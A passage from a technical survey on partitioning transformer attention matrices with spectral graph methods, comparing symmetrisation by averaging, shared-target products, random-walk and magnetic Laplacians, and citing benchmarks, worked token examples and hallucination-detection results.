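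Erel and colleagues also use π itself, which they call TokenRank, to measure each token's importance, adding jumps to the walk to guarantee that π exists. They trained simple classifiers on maps of token importance. On the image model DINOv2, accuracy was 93.3% with TokenRank and 91.3% with column sums, which measure the attention each token receives directly. On CLIP, which matches images to text, the figures were 76.1% and 75.8%. This is modest evidence for using π instead of column sums as the volume in a cut.

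One method for combining heads gives more weight to those whose attention matrix A has a larger second eigenvalue λ₂, since a large |λ₂| means that the walk settles slowly. For one head of a DINO model, λ₂ was 0.44 on a real photograph and 0.16 on random pixels. But in the segmentation test, the weighting raised accuracy only from 84.00 to 84.12.

When A is asymmetric, |λ₂| can be large even if the words don't form low-cut groups. In the verb–noun example from the previous section, the eigenvalues are 1, −1, 0 and 0, so |λ₂| is as large as possible even though the walker leaves its word class at every step. The real part of an eigenvalue is more reliable. Chung proved that λ, the second-smallest eigenvalue of ℒ, is at most 1 − Re ρ for every eigenvalue ρ of A other than the leading 1. If one of these other eigenvalues is close to 1, a low-cut group is therefore guaranteed to exist.

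The reverse does not hold. Suppose tokens 1 and 3 each split their attention equally between tokens 1 and 2, and tokens 2 and 4 split theirs equally between tokens 3 and 4. The eigenvalues of A are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the same as for a matrix with identical rows, which has no groups. With identical rows, every split has an Ncut of 1, but here isolating token 1 gives an Ncut of 0.67, and λ is 0.5. Chung's paper also states that λ is at least the smallest value of 1 − |ρ|, which is 1 for this matrix, so that part of the theorem is wrong. The eigenvalues of ℒ are a safer guide to cuts than those of A.

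### Eigenvalues of a masked matrix

Because a masked A is triangular, its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, which in the masked example above are 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Moving all of token 4's attention from token 3 to token 1 would change which tokens belong together but leave every eigenvalue the same, including λ₂ = 0.7, which is just token 3's attention to itself. Teleportation does not help, because it only multiplies every eigenvalue except the leading 1 by 1 − r.

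The same problem affects the Laplacian D − A if the masked matrix A is not symmetrised first. The Laplacian is also triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, D_ii − A_ii. If D contains the row sums, the eigenvalues are 1 − A_ii. If D contains the column sums, they also depend on how much attention each token receives. Normalising by the degrees rescales the entries but leaves the matrix triangular.

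Such eigenvalues can still be useful for other purposes. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to detect hallucinations from the largest Laplacian eigenvalues of a model's attention. It outperformed the other methods they tested, and the results were stable across different prompts and numbers of eigenvalues. *MMD-Flagger* (2025) reuses these features, joining the top 10 or 100 eigenvalues from every layer and head into one list.

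Eigenvalues can help distinguish true statements from false ones without describing groups, because how strongly tokens attend to themselves, or how much attention they receive, may well differ between the two. Finding groups in masked attention requires the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix, such as S or the directed Laplacian of a walk with jumps.

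## The case against symmetrising attention

Averaging, the similarity products and the directed Laplacian all turn attention into an undirected graph before cutting it. One objection is that direction is what a reader wants to learn from attention, so a grouping method should keep it. Another is that anyone who wants a symmetric graph should compare the tokens' feature vectors instead, because similarity between vectors is already symmetric.

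### Measures that ignore orientation

*Self-Attention as Transport* turns the objection about direction into a theorem. It scales an attention matrix by its row sums and its column sums:

D_Q^(−1/2) · A · D_K^(−1/2)

Here D_Q holds the row sums and D_K the column sums. Softmax makes every row sum 1, so this is the matrix R = A·diag(c)^(−1/2) whose singular vectors gave the co-clusters of senders and receivers. R is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric (skew) part. Transposing R flips the sign of only the antisymmetric part.

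By the theorem, any quantity computed from the singular values of R, or from the eigenvalues of its symmetric part, is the same for R and Rᵀ. The singular values are unchanged because their squares are the eigenvalues of both RRᵀ and RᵀR, and transposing R swaps these two products. Such a quantity can show that attention is asymmetric, but not in which direction. The paper also proves that all the measures unchanged by transposition together determine R up to a transpose, so direction is the only information such measures must lose.

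The theorem matters less for real attention heads than it might seem. Under a causal mask, we already know the direction of every link, and in the transposed matrix tokens would attend to later ones. Even without a mask, softmax can produce the transposed operator only if every column sum c_j is 1, because the leading singular vectors of R are constant over the senders and equal to √c_j over the receivers, and transposing R swaps them.

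The theorem is about eigenvalues and singular values, but partitions also depend on eigenvectors, which the paper notes it does not always constrain. Transposing R exchanges its left and right singular vectors, so the shared-target groups of A become the shared-source groups of Aᵀ, and a matrix's shared-target and shared-source groups often differ. Averaging, however, gives the same graph S and the same groups for A, Aᵀ and every other attention matrix with the same symmetric part. The directed Laplacian also stays the same when the walk is run backwards, because this only swaps the two flows it averages.

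The paper lists the Laplacian eigenvalues that Binkowski and colleagues used to detect hallucinations as a blind method, on the ground that they come from a symmetrised graph. This is doubtful if the masked Laplacian stays triangular, because its eigenvalues can then depend on the column sums of A. Transposing A replaces each column sum with a row sum of 1, so it can change the eigenvalues.

### The asymmetry coefficient

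To measure how much a symmetric method discards, *Self-Attention as Transport* defines the asymmetry coefficient G as the size of the antisymmetric part divided by the size of R. The size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Expanding the squares gives

G² = ½ (1 − Σ R_ij R_ji / Σ R_ij²)

G is 0 when R is symmetric. Attention weights are never negative, so the fraction can't be negative either, and G is at most 1/√2, or about 0.71.

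The paper proves that G limits how much a measure can depend on orientation. If a measure changes by at most L for each unit of change in R, transposing R changes it by at most 2L times the size of R's antisymmetric part. When G is close to zero, transposing R barely changes any measure with a moderate L. G is the same for R and Rᵀ, so it measures the amount of asymmetry but not its direction. To recover the direction, the paper suggests comparing R − Rᵀ with a template of the expected flow.

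G does not distinguish harmless asymmetry from circulation. It is 0.36 for the three-token matrix with a sink, whose walk is reversible, and 0.53 for the matrix that circulates, although only the circulating matrix has asymmetry that rescaling cannot remove.

Under a causal mask, R_ij R_ji is zero unless i = j. The fraction in the formula is then the share of squared weight on the diagonal, so G depends on how strongly tokens attend to themselves and on how concentrated the rest of their attention is. Swapping the weights that a token gives to two earlier tokens changes G only through the column scaling. The paper notes the extreme case, in which G = 0 means that every token attends only to itself. But the formula also implies that in a decoder-only model, which has a causal mask throughout, G depends little on which earlier tokens receive the attention.

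The column scaling can also break a bound that the paper proves for sinks. If every token after the first gives at least a share s of its attention to the first token, G is at least s/2 for the raw matrix A, whatever the length of the text. G can fall below s/2 for the scaled matrix R. Suppose each of 100 tokens gives half its attention to an opening token and half to itself. G is 0.50 for A but only 0.07 for R, below the bound of 0.25, because the scaling divides the sink's column by its large sum.

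### Evidence from hallucination detection

*Self-Attention as Transport* tests both kinds of measure on hallucination detection and does not partition any tokens. Each model reads a prompt followed by a supplied answer, and a classifier uses the attention matrices to predict whether the answer is factual or hallucinated. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a random hallucinated answer ranks above a random factual one, so 0.5 is chance. Length alone scored 0.96 on the HaluEval dataset, so the comparison ranks answers of similar length against each other.

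The symmetric features come from the sender–receiver graph. Two summarise its conductance, which is the cut of the best group found divided by the smaller of the volumes on either side of the cut. The third is how much the second singular value, σ₂, varies across heads. The direction feature is the variation in G. The table gives the scores on HaluEval.

| Model | Type | Symmetric features | G alone | Both |
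|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | decoder-only | 0.750 | 0.627 | 0.750 |
| Pythia-160M | decoder-only | 0.828 | 0.816 | 0.837 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | decoder-only | 0.721 | 0.539 | 0.745 |
| BERT | encoder-only | 0.547 | 0.578 | 0.569 |
| Flan-T5, decoder part | encoder–decoder | 0.768 | 0.779 | 0.756 |

The paper sets out the limits of symmetric methods, but it concludes that the symmetric side carries most of the signal in decoder-only models. A further test on HaluEval supports this. Across five newer decoder-only models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, single symmetric features scored between 0.66 and 0.79, while G scored between 0.54 and 0.65. The paper's results are some of the better evidence for using symmetric methods.

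That evidence comes mostly from HaluEval, where length is hardest to control for, according to the paper. Most scores on the other two datasets were close to chance, and for Pythia-160M, G scored higher than the symmetric features on both (0.594 against 0.543, and 0.605 against 0.530). The published scores also cannot fall below 0.5, because the evaluation uses the true labels to decide whether a high or a low value signals a hallucination.

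Adding G to the symmetric features clearly improved the score in 5 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, and the average gain over all 15 was 0.012. One of the five gains is for attention between Flan-T5's encoder and decoder, a rectangular matrix for which G is undefined, according to the paper. The weak results for G are also hard to read as evidence that direction is unimportant, because G in a masked model carries little information about where attention goes.

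The results for the symmetric features support some graphs more than others. σ₂ comes from R, so its success supports the shared-target matrix M = RRᵀ more directly than it supports averaging. The information that low conductance gives about an answer comes mostly from the column sums, which measure how much attention each token receives, rather than from how the links are arranged. When the paper compared heads with random matrices that had the same column sums, the score for conductance fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, while the score for σ₂ stayed between 0.72 and 0.80.

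### Groups defined by one-way flow

Keeping the direction of links changes what counts as a group. Hayashi, Aksoy and Park (2022), in *Skew-Symmetric Adjacency Matrices for Clustering Directed Graphs*, distinguish density-based groups, which have many links inside and few between them, from flow-based groups, where the links between two groups run mostly one way. In a food web, for example, sharks and dolphins belong to the same flow-based group because they eat the same kinds of animals, even if they never eat each other.

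Suppose a text contains two dates, each with a day, a month and a year. In one unmasked head, each day splits its attention equally between the two months, each month between the two years, and each year between the two days. The natural groups are the days, the months and the years, and all attention goes from one group to the next in a cycle.

In the averaged graph S, all links run between these groups. The natural grouping has a three-way Ncut of 3, the worst possible, while pairing tokens from different groups gives 2.25. Every column sums to 1, so the stationary distribution is uniform and the directed Laplacian gives the same cuts.

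A magnetic Laplacian keeps the averaged weight S_ij but attaches an angle to it, which makes the matrix entries complex numbers. The entry from i to j has the opposite angle to the entry from j to i, so the matrix is Hermitian. Its eigenvalues are therefore real, and there is again a smallest one. In an unweighted graph, a one-way link gets an angle of 360° × q, where the user chooses q, and a mutual link gets none. Attention usually runs both ways with unequal weights, so one can scale that angle by (A_ij − A_ji)/(A_ij + A_ji).

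The eigenvectors then place each token at a point in the complex plane. A link adds nothing to the eigenvalue if the sender's point is the receiver's point turned by the link's angle. With q = 1/3, every link in the example turns by 120°, and three such turns make a full circle. Placing the days, months and years 120° apart therefore gives an eigenvalue of 0. In the Laplacian of S (equivalent to q = 0), the same pattern has an eigenvalue of 1.5, the highest. With q = 1/4, the turns add up to only 270°, and the lowest eigenvalue is 0.13. The choice of q thus favours loops of a particular length, which a user may not know beforehand. Noël has applied a magnetic Laplacian to attention graphs.

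Hermitian clustering, a method by Cucuringu and colleagues, drops the averaged weights and keeps only the differences, A − Aᵀ. It multiplies this matrix by the square root of −1, which makes it Hermitian, and groups the points by their entries in the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. In the example, the only non-zero eigenvalues are √3 and −√3, and their eigenvectors again separate days, months and years by 120°.

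Hayashi and colleagues show that the complex numbers are unnecessary. The matrix A − Aᵀ is real and skew-symmetric, which means that transposing it reverses every sign. Its real singular vectors place the points at the same distances from one another as the complex version does, so k-means should find the same groups, with much less computation. On graphs of 5,000 points, the skew-symmetric version ran about 13 times faster.

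Block-cyclic methods use the eigenvalues of the random walk itself to find loops. In the example, A has the three cube roots of 1 as eigenvalues, two of which are complex, and the real and imaginary parts of a complex eigenvector separate the three groups. Under a causal mask, all the eigenvalues are real, and teleportation leaves them real, so these methods cannot find loops this way.

Undirected graphs can also find such groups. The two days have identical rows in A, as do the two months and the two years, so the shared-target matrix M separates them with an Ncut of 0. M loses the order of the loop, but the sender–receiver graph keeps it, since one co-cluster contains the days as senders and the months as receivers. The case for Hermitian and skew-symmetric methods therefore depends on how well they do when the pattern is less clean.

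### How flow-based methods perform

Hayashi and colleagues compared the methods on random graphs with known groups. Each graph had 5,000 points in five groups of 1,000. Any two points were equally likely to be linked, whether or not they shared a group, so only the direction of the links carried information about the groups. The noise level, between 0 and 0.3, was the probability that a link between two groups ran against the main direction.

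The experiments covered three arrangements of the groups: a loop, a hierarchy with no loops, and a randomly chosen direction between every pair of groups. Hermitian and skew-symmetric clustering tended to recover the groups best, ahead of a block-cyclic method, a method based on singular vectors of A, and the sum AAᵀ + AᵀA without degree discounting. The number of singular vectors made a large difference. A single pair worked best for the loop when links were sparse, while choosing the number from a gap in the singular values worked better for the random directions.

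This comparison shows that flow-based methods do better than the similarity products when direction is the only signal. It does not include plain averaging, which would find no clusters because the averaged graph is equally dense everywhere. Attention weights, however, vary greatly, and two tokens may belong together because one attends strongly to the other.

Skew-symmetric clustering also worked on a real food web from Florida Bay, with 118 species and 1,714 links. It sorted the species into five levels, and only 8 links ran against the hierarchy. An earlier method had 5 such links, but it left more links inside its groups.

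Attention has a problem that food webs do not. For two groups, Hayashi and colleagues measure flow by the difference between the weight running one way and the weight running the other, which they call trade flow. For an attention matrix, as noted earlier, this difference is simply

out(U) − in(U) = |U| − c(U)

The split with the largest trade flow therefore puts every token with a column sum above 1 on one side and every token with a sum below 1 on the other, regardless of how the links are arranged. This means a two-way flow cut of attention amounts to sorting tokens by how much attention they receive. In the earlier four-token example, with column sums of 1.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, the cut isolates token 1.

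With three or more groups, the links matter again. No two-way split of the dates has any net flow, but each of the three pairs of groups has a trade flow of 2. Loosely connected parts of a text cause a different problem, which Hayashi and colleagues illustrate with two separate loops of three points. Rotating the labels on one loop doesn't change the total trade flow, so the days from one passage could just as well be grouped with the months from another.

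### Cutting feature similarity instead

The other objection is that symmetrising is unnecessary, because the graph can be built from token features instead of attention. A transformer has a feature vector for each token at every layer, and the similarity between two vectors, such as their cosine similarity, is the same in both directions. The only remaining requirement for a normalised cut is that the weights be non-negative.

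TokenCut and MaskCut use this approach to find objects in images without labels. They pass an image through the model DINO, which divides it into small patches and treats each patch as a token. They compare the patches' final-layer features and set each similarity to one of two values, so that every pair of patches is either linked or almost unlinked. The second eigenvector of Shi and Malik's equation splits this graph, and one side becomes the object. TokenCut finds a single object, while MaskCut removes the patches it has found and cuts again to find more.

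In *Deciphering 'What' and 'Where' Visual Pathways from Spectral Clustering*, Zhang, Yunis and Maire (2023) tested whether attention could replace the features. They used 1,449 images from the PASCAL VOC dataset and matched each region to the true label it overlapped most. The table shows the resulting overlap (mIoU) for DINO, the image–text model CLIP, and MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches.

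| Input and method | DINO | CLIP | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final features, k-means | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Final features, Ncut | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Final features, MaskCut | 0.64 | – | – |
| Final attention, Ncut | 0.58 | – | – |
| Attention from all layers, joint clustering | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

For DINO, replacing the final features with the final attention matrix lowered the score of the normalised cut from 0.73 to 0.58. This is the most direct evidence for applying the cut to features instead of attention. But it covers only one model and one layer, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how they made the attention matrix symmetric, so a different rule might have done better. The features also did just as well with k-means, which uses no graph.

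The best score for every model came from attention. Joint clustering treats each head of each layer as its own graph and looks for patterns x that fit all the graphs. For a single pattern, it maximises the average of xᵀAx over the heads, where A is the ordinary attention matrix. Zhang and colleagues start from the exponentiated scores, and dividing these by their row totals gives A. The method finds ten patterns by gradient descent and groups the patches with k-means.

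This method still symmetrises attention implicitly. As in Meilă and Pentney's weighted cut, the skew part of A contributes nothing to xᵀAx, so xᵀAx equals xᵀSx. Joint clustering therefore averages the two directions, and its success counts in favour of averaging. But it also uses every layer, whereas the feature-based methods in the comparison use only the last, so the gain from 0.73 to 0.78 could come from the extra layers rather than from attention.

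Zhang and colleagues found that simply averaging the attention matrices over layers often produced a matrix on which the cut could not be solved reliably. Using more layers did not always help. On 200 images with the image generator Stable Diffusion, all 16 attention layers together scored 0.75, while the six decoder layers alone scored 0.80.

### What tokens contain and where information moves

Defenders of attention graphs can reply that attention shows where information moves between tokens, whereas features show what each token contains. Two mentions of the same word may have similar features, so a feature graph would link them even if neither draws on the other. It would miss the link between a verb and a subject that the verb draws on heavily if their features are very different.

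Zhang and colleagues found a split of this kind inside Stable Diffusion. They built one graph from the similarity of value vectors, which carry the content that attention passes on, and another from the match between queries and keys, which determines where attention goes. Both graphs linked patches across many images. The table compares the regions each graph produced. In the left-or-right test, the true labels separate objects of the same kind that appear on opposite sides of an image.

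| Test | Value graph | Query–key graph |
|---|---|---|
| Object categories, COCO-Stuff (mIoU, %) | 25.4 | 12.4 |
| Object categories, Cityscapes (mIoU, %) | 16.2 | 10.9 |
| Categories split into left and right (mIoU, %) | 5.1 | 10.1 |
| Error in predicting a patch's position | 43.1 | 19.5 |

The value graph was better for recognising what a patch showed, and the query–key graph was better for recognising where it was. This supports the reply, since the two graphs clearly carry different information. It also means that cutting an attention graph to find tokens with related meanings may group them by position instead. The result comes from one image generator, and where a patch lies in a picture differs from where information moves in a text.

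Attention weights alone don't determine where information moves. When the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B is idle, for example, its strongest links carry almost no information. Multiplying each weight A_ij by the norm of token j's value vector would weaken those links, but the rows would no longer sum to 1 and the matrix would still be asymmetric.

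## Whether the choice changes the components

In the earlier four-token example, averaging, shared targets and the random walk all produced the same two pairs of tokens. On a matrix with only six tokens, the three methods can produce different components.

### Six tokens

Suppose tokens a1 and a2 attend only to token x, tokens b1 and b2 attend only to token y, and x and y attend only to each other. An attention head could come close to this pattern if the other words in each of two clauses attended to that clause's verb and the two verbs attended to each other. The zeros in this example are exact, whereas a real softmax would give small positive weights.

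In the averaged graph S, a link of weight 0.5 connects each reader to the token it reads, and a link of weight 1 connects x and y. The degrees are 0.5 for each reader and 2 each for x and y. Separating {a1, a2, x} from {b1, b2, y} cuts only the link between x and y, so the cut is 1, each side has a volume of 3, and the Ncut is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. The next best split has an Ncut of 1.03.

The shared-target similarity AAᵀ gives different groups. Tokens a1, a2 and y all put their whole attention on x, so their rows are identical. The rows of b1, b2 and x are also identical to each other. AAᵀ has links of weight 1 within {a1, a2, y} and within {b1, b2, x} and none between them, so this split has an Ncut of 0. Discounting popular targets reduces the link weights from 1 to 1/3 but doesn't change the groups. In the averaged graph, the same split cuts every link and has an Ncut of 2.

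The shared-source similarity AᵀA links two different tokens only if some token attends to both. Here each token attends to exactly one other, so there are no such links. The only non-zero entries are the self-links of x and y, both 3. If small equal weights replaced the zeros, the best cut would put x and y on opposite sides, but each reader would fit almost equally well on either side.

A random walker that starts on a reader leaves on its first step and never returns. It then alternates between x and y, so π is 0.5 for each and 0 for all four readers. A group containing only readers has a cut ratio of 0/0, and any split that separates x from y has a normalised cut of 2, because the walker crosses the boundary at every step.

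Teleportation makes the cut well defined. With a jump rate of 0.15, the walker reaches a reader only by jumping, so each reader holds 0.15/6 = 0.025 of its time, and x and y hold 0.45 each. For the split that averaging prefers, the walker leaves {a1, a2, x} from x with probability 0.85 + 0.075 = 0.925, and from either reader with probability 0.075. The flow out is

0.45 × 0.925 + 0.05 × 0.075 = 0.42

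Both sides have a volume of 0.5, so the Ncut is 0.42 × (2 + 2) = 1.68.

Separating any set R of readers from the rest gives a lower normalised cut than the split from averaging. No token attends to a reader, so the walker's next step has the same chance of landing in R from every token, and that chance is π(R). The flow out of R is therefore π(R)(1 − π(R)), and multiplying by 1/π(R) + 1/(1 − π(R)) gives exactly 1. Of the 31 ways to split six tokens in two, 15 keep x and y together, and all 15 tie at 1. The tie holds at every jump rate, and the split from averaging has a lower value only when the rate exceeds 0.75. Replacing the exact zeros with small equal weights would not break the tie, because those weights would act just like jumps.

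| Split | Averaged graph | Shared targets | Walk with 15% jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a1, a2, x} and {b1, b2, y} | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1.68 |
| {a1, a2, y} and {b1, b2, x} | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.85 |
| {x, y} and the four readers | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even with the same Laplacian, the components can depend on how the relaxed solution is rounded. For the walk with jumps, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the directed Laplacian is 0.98, and the signs of its eigenvector separate {a1, a2, x} from {b1, b2, y}, with a normalised cut of 1.68. Trying several thresholds on the eigenvector, as Shi and Malik did, finds the split that isolates {a1, a2}, which has a lower normalised cut.

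Each graph measures a different relation between tokens. Averaging groups tokens with those they attend to. Linking tokens by shared targets groups y with the two other tokens that attend to x. Linking them by shared sources finds no tokens that others attend to together. The random-walk graph has no sets that attention seldom leaves, because the walk soon moves back and forth between x and y wherever it starts.

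### When the criteria agree

In an undirected graph, the groups of a low cut also tend to contain points that behave alike, meaning that a walker's chance of stepping into any given other group is the same from every member. Meilă and Pentney show that having a low cut and grouping points that behave alike become separate criteria when the matrix is asymmetric. In the six-token matrix, a1, a2 and y behave alike because each always sends the walker to the other group, {b1, b2, x}. An eigenvector of A with eigenvalue −1 separates the two groups, with entries of 1 for a1, a2 and y and −1 for b1, b2 and x.

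Meilă and Pentney also give a condition under which the two criteria lead to the same result. For attention, with group size as volume, their matrix is B = I − A and its symmetric part is I − S. Let V be the span of the K eigenvectors of I − S with the smallest eigenvalues. Multiplying any vector in V by B or Bᵀ must give a vector in V, and the eigenvalues of B on V must be smaller in magnitude than its other eigenvalues. A matrix that meets this condition has what they call a "symmetric core", even if its other entries are asymmetric.

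The six-token matrix fails this test. The first eigenvector of I − S has entries of 0.37 for the readers and 1 for x and y. Multiplying it by A gives the all-ones vector, which is not a linear combination of the first two eigenvectors. A user could run the same test on a real head by multiplying the leading eigenvectors of S by A and by Aᵀ and measuring how much of the result falls outside the eigenvectors' span. A small remainder would be a reason to expect a low cut and similar behaviour to agree.

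*Parametrized Power-Iteration Clustering for Directed Graphs* (2022) points out that Hermitian methods have a different aim, which is to find flow-based groups. One should therefore expect different components from these methods, and disagreement alone does not show that either result is wrong.

### Benchmarks with known clusters

Meilă and Pentney plot an asymmetric matrix A with three clusters, which are clear in the first eigenvector of their own matrix H. When they replace A with AᵀA, the clusters are partly blurred and none of the eigenvectors is constant within each cluster.

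They then compared methods on three kinds of data where the correct clusters are known:

- The synthetic data consist of 20 matrices, each with 400 points in six clusters. Links within a cluster have random weights between 0 and 1, and links between clusters have small random weights. (The published description puts the large weights between clusters, which must be a slip.)
- The protein data cover 960 sequences from five folds, which are groups of proteins with a similar structure. The Smith–Waterman algorithm, which aligns two sequences, supplies the similarities, and these can differ by direction.
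- The web data, from the WebKB collection, have 3,946 pages from the computer science departments of four universities, with 8,308 links. The correct cluster of a page is its university.

Every method placed the points in a space of a few dimensions and then clustered them. Meilă and Pentney ran two clustering routines on each result and reported whichever did better, which slightly understates the error of every method. The table gives the clustering error, the share of points in the wrong cluster, for the methods closest to those discussed so far. The random walk follows links with probability 0.85.

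| Graph | Volume | Synthetic | Proteins | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed, A | out-degree | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.002 |
| Directed, A | group size | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| A + Aᵀ | degree | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| A + Aᵀ | group size | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| AAᵀ | degree | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| AAᵀ | group size | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Left singular vectors of A | – | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Random walk with jumps | time on each point | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

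The choice can change the components. On the web pages, the directed cut with out-degree as volume misplaced about 8 pages, while averaging A and Aᵀ misplaced about 40 and using AAᵀ misplaced more than 2,200.

The synthetic data give weaker evidence of a gap between the directed cut and averaging. The error under averaging had a variance of 0.01 over the 20 matrices, so its mean has a standard error of about 0.02, as large as the gap between 0.03 and 0.05. The weights inside a cluster are random in both directions, so direction seems to carry no information about the clusters that averaging could remove. The gap of 0.09 between the directed cut and AAᵀ is harder to attribute to chance.

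On the proteins, the ranking depends on details such as how volume is defined. AAᵀ did slightly better than averaging when volume was the degree and slightly worse when it was group size. The left singular vectors tied with one version of the directed cut. By variation of information, a second measure of how far two groupings differ, the best method was multidimensional scaling, a general technique for placing points on a map. It scored 0.96, against 1.08 for the better directed cut. Even the method with the lowest clustering error put a third of the sequences in the wrong group. Meilă and Pentney explain that folds contain smaller families, and that algorithms tend to divide the data by family instead.

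The choice of volume affected the error as much as the symmetrisation did. For the same averaged web graph, replacing the degree with group size raised the error from 0.01 to 0.68. On the proteins, however, group size gave the lower error for all three graphs. The results are hard to apply to attention, where every out-degree is 1 and the top two rows of the table describe a single method. We cannot tell from the benchmark which of the two rows that method would resemble.

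AAᵀ probably did badly on the web pages because the pages have only about two links each. Many pages from the same department share no target, so the AAᵀ graph can break into disconnected pieces, which can be separated with a normalised cut of zero. Softmax attention has no missing links, so it would not fail in quite this way. It is also unclear which product scored 0.57. Under Meilă and Pentney's convention of transposing link matrices, AAᵀ would compare pages by shared sources, but their description of the web data has A_ij = 1 when page i links to page j, which would make AAᵀ compare pages by shared targets.

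Satuluri and Parthasarathy found the opposite ranking, with shared links giving more meaningful clusters than directed cuts. This may be partly because they discounted hubs, whereas Meilă and Pentney used plain AAᵀ. The ranking also depends on what counts as a correct cluster. Most links in the web data stay within one university, so a method that looks for dense links has an advantage. When Zhou and colleagues tested methods for finding students' pages, shared links did as well as flow. A page's university can be inferred mainly from which pages it is linked to, whereas its type can be inferred from the kind of pages it links to, much as word class could in the verb–noun example.

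### A triangular test matrix

Of Meilă and Pentney's experiments, the last looks the most like causal attention. They built a matrix of 600 points in four clusters, with links that run only from a point to later points. A link has probability 0.05 within a cluster and 0.005 between clusters. If the clusters are equal in size, about three-quarters of the links stay within a cluster. The last point links to itself, so a random walk ends there and every other point has a π of zero.

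The directed cut with out-degree as volume had the lowest error, and the version with group size was close. The random walk with jumps did badly, although Meilă and Pentney say it differs from the other two only in how it weights the points. They attribute the failure to π, which was concentrated on the last few points of each cluster almost regardless of the links inside it. They tried a wide range of jump settings and showed the best one, 0.01. They define this number as the share of steps that follow links, but the concentration they describe fits a jump rate of 1% better.

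Reversing the order of the points makes the matrix lower-triangular, like attention under a causal mask. Both walks move in one direction and end at a single point, and adding jumps gives both a π that reflects position more than groups. The experiment is therefore a good reason to distrust π as a volume for masked attention.

This comparison is a weaker guide to which volume to use instead. Its matrix imitates a transposed citation network, in which A_ij = 1 means that the later paper j cites the earlier paper i, so a paper's out-degree is the number of citations it receives. Causal attention, in which later tokens attend to earlier ones, corresponds to the network before it is transposed. For attention, the winning method therefore corresponds to the weighted cut of Aᵀ, with attention received as the volume, and not to the cut based on I − S.

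That volume worked well because the most highly linked points in this matrix almost define its clusters. In attention, the most attended token is often a sink, which may be unrelated to any group. The test matrix is also sparse, with links of 0 or 1 and almost no self-links, while a masked head gives some weight to every earlier token and to the token itself.

### A check on attention itself

Noël tested the effect of direction on real attention in *Training-Free Spectral Fingerprints of Voice Processing in Transformers*. The paper measures how attention in three models changes when a sentence goes from the active to the passive voice, in 20 languages. Each language has at least ten paraphrases in each voice according to the main text, but an appendix mentions three. For each layer's averaged graph, Noël subtracts the active version's Fiedler value λ₂ from the passive version's, then averages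 the differences over layers 2 to 5.

Noël then repeated the analysis with a directed random-walk Laplacian and a magnetic Laplacian. The change in λ₂ kept its sign and first peaked in the same layer, and its size stayed within 15% of the value from averaging. The table gives the mean change over languages.

| Laplacian | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3-Mini | LLaMA-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged graph (default) | 0.019 | −0.112 | −0.012 |
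| Directed random walk | 0.017 | −0.101 | −0.010 |
| Magnetic, phase 0.2 | 0.018 | −0.107 | −0.011 |

The printed figures for LLaMA differ by 17%, which rounding could account for. This is only weak evidence that averaging loses nothing important, because both alternatives are similar to averaging.

For an attention matrix, the directed version simplifies to I − S. The default also uses S, but divides each row by its degree. The comparison therefore tests two ways of normalising the same averaged graph, and any two attention matrices with the same S would give the same result.

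At a phase of 0.2 radians (about 11°), the magnetic Laplacian contains very little information about direction. It multiplies the symmetric part of A by cos 0.2 = 0.98 and the skew part by sin 0.2 = 0.20. The skew part's effect on an eigenvalue is smaller still. Because vᵀKv is zero for any real vector v and skew matrix K, the leading term vanishes, and what remains grows with the square of the phase, which is 0.04. The exception is a repeated eigenvalue, as in a loop of three tokens where each attends only to the next. Direction matters about as much as it can in this loop, yet a phase of 0.2 lowers λ₂ by only 12%, from 1.50 to 1.32.

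Noël reports that the results were insensitive to phases from 0.1 to 0.5. A phase of 0.5 lowers λ₂ for the loop by about a third, but all three models have a causal mask, so their attention contains no such loops. Every link between two different tokens runs from the later one to the earlier one and gets the same phase. The magnetic Laplacian therefore depends only on S and the order of the tokens, and contains no information about direction that a user of S lacks.

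Another limitation is that λ₂ does not show where a cut falls, so two methods could produce the same numbers throughout the table and still divide every sentence differently. If tokens x and y in the six-token example swapped places in the matrix, λ₂ would stay the same, but a1 would belong with a different token. Subtracting one λ₂ from another also removes any effect that direction has equally on both sentences.

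The robustness table also does not match the paper's other results. For Phi-3-Mini, the results by language show a change of −0.446 for English, −0.134 for French and no more than about 0.02 in size for the other 18 languages. Even if all 18 were −0.02, the mean would be −0.047, less than half the −0.112 in the table. For Qwen2.5-7B, the text describes negative changes for every type of language, but the table has a positive mean. The table may come from a different set of sentences, but the paper does not explain the difference.

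### Partitions of real attention

No published study appears to have partitioned the same attention matrices using averaging, the similarity products and the directed Laplacian, and compared the resulting groups. The evidence that the choice changes the components of real attention is therefore indirect.

*In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models* comes close in one respect, because it partitions causal attention between data points whose true groups are known. Before fine-tuning, partitioning the attention from the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B gave 85% accuracy, compared with 74% for the model's written answers. The paper applies a single symmetrisation and does not give its formula. If the rule combines A_ij and A_ji entry by entry, it is probably the average or the maximum, since the minimum and the geometric mean would have left no links. The accuracy result shows that one symmetrisation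 can recover groups, but not how well shared targets or a random walk would have done on the same matrices.

The nearest thing to a comparison comes from image generation. *Unsupervised Segmentation by Diffusing, Walking and Cutting* (Ivanova, Aversa and colleagues, 2024) cuts the attention matrix between image patches in Stable Diffusion in two ways. One treats the matrix as a random walk and uses its second eigenvector directly. The other compares the matrix's rows, by dot product or cosine similarity, and applies an ordinary normalised cut. The dot product of two rows is an entry of AAᵀ, so the dot-product version uses the shared-target similarity. Cosine similarity also divides by the lengths of the rows, which removes the advantage that plain AAᵀ gives to concentrated attention.

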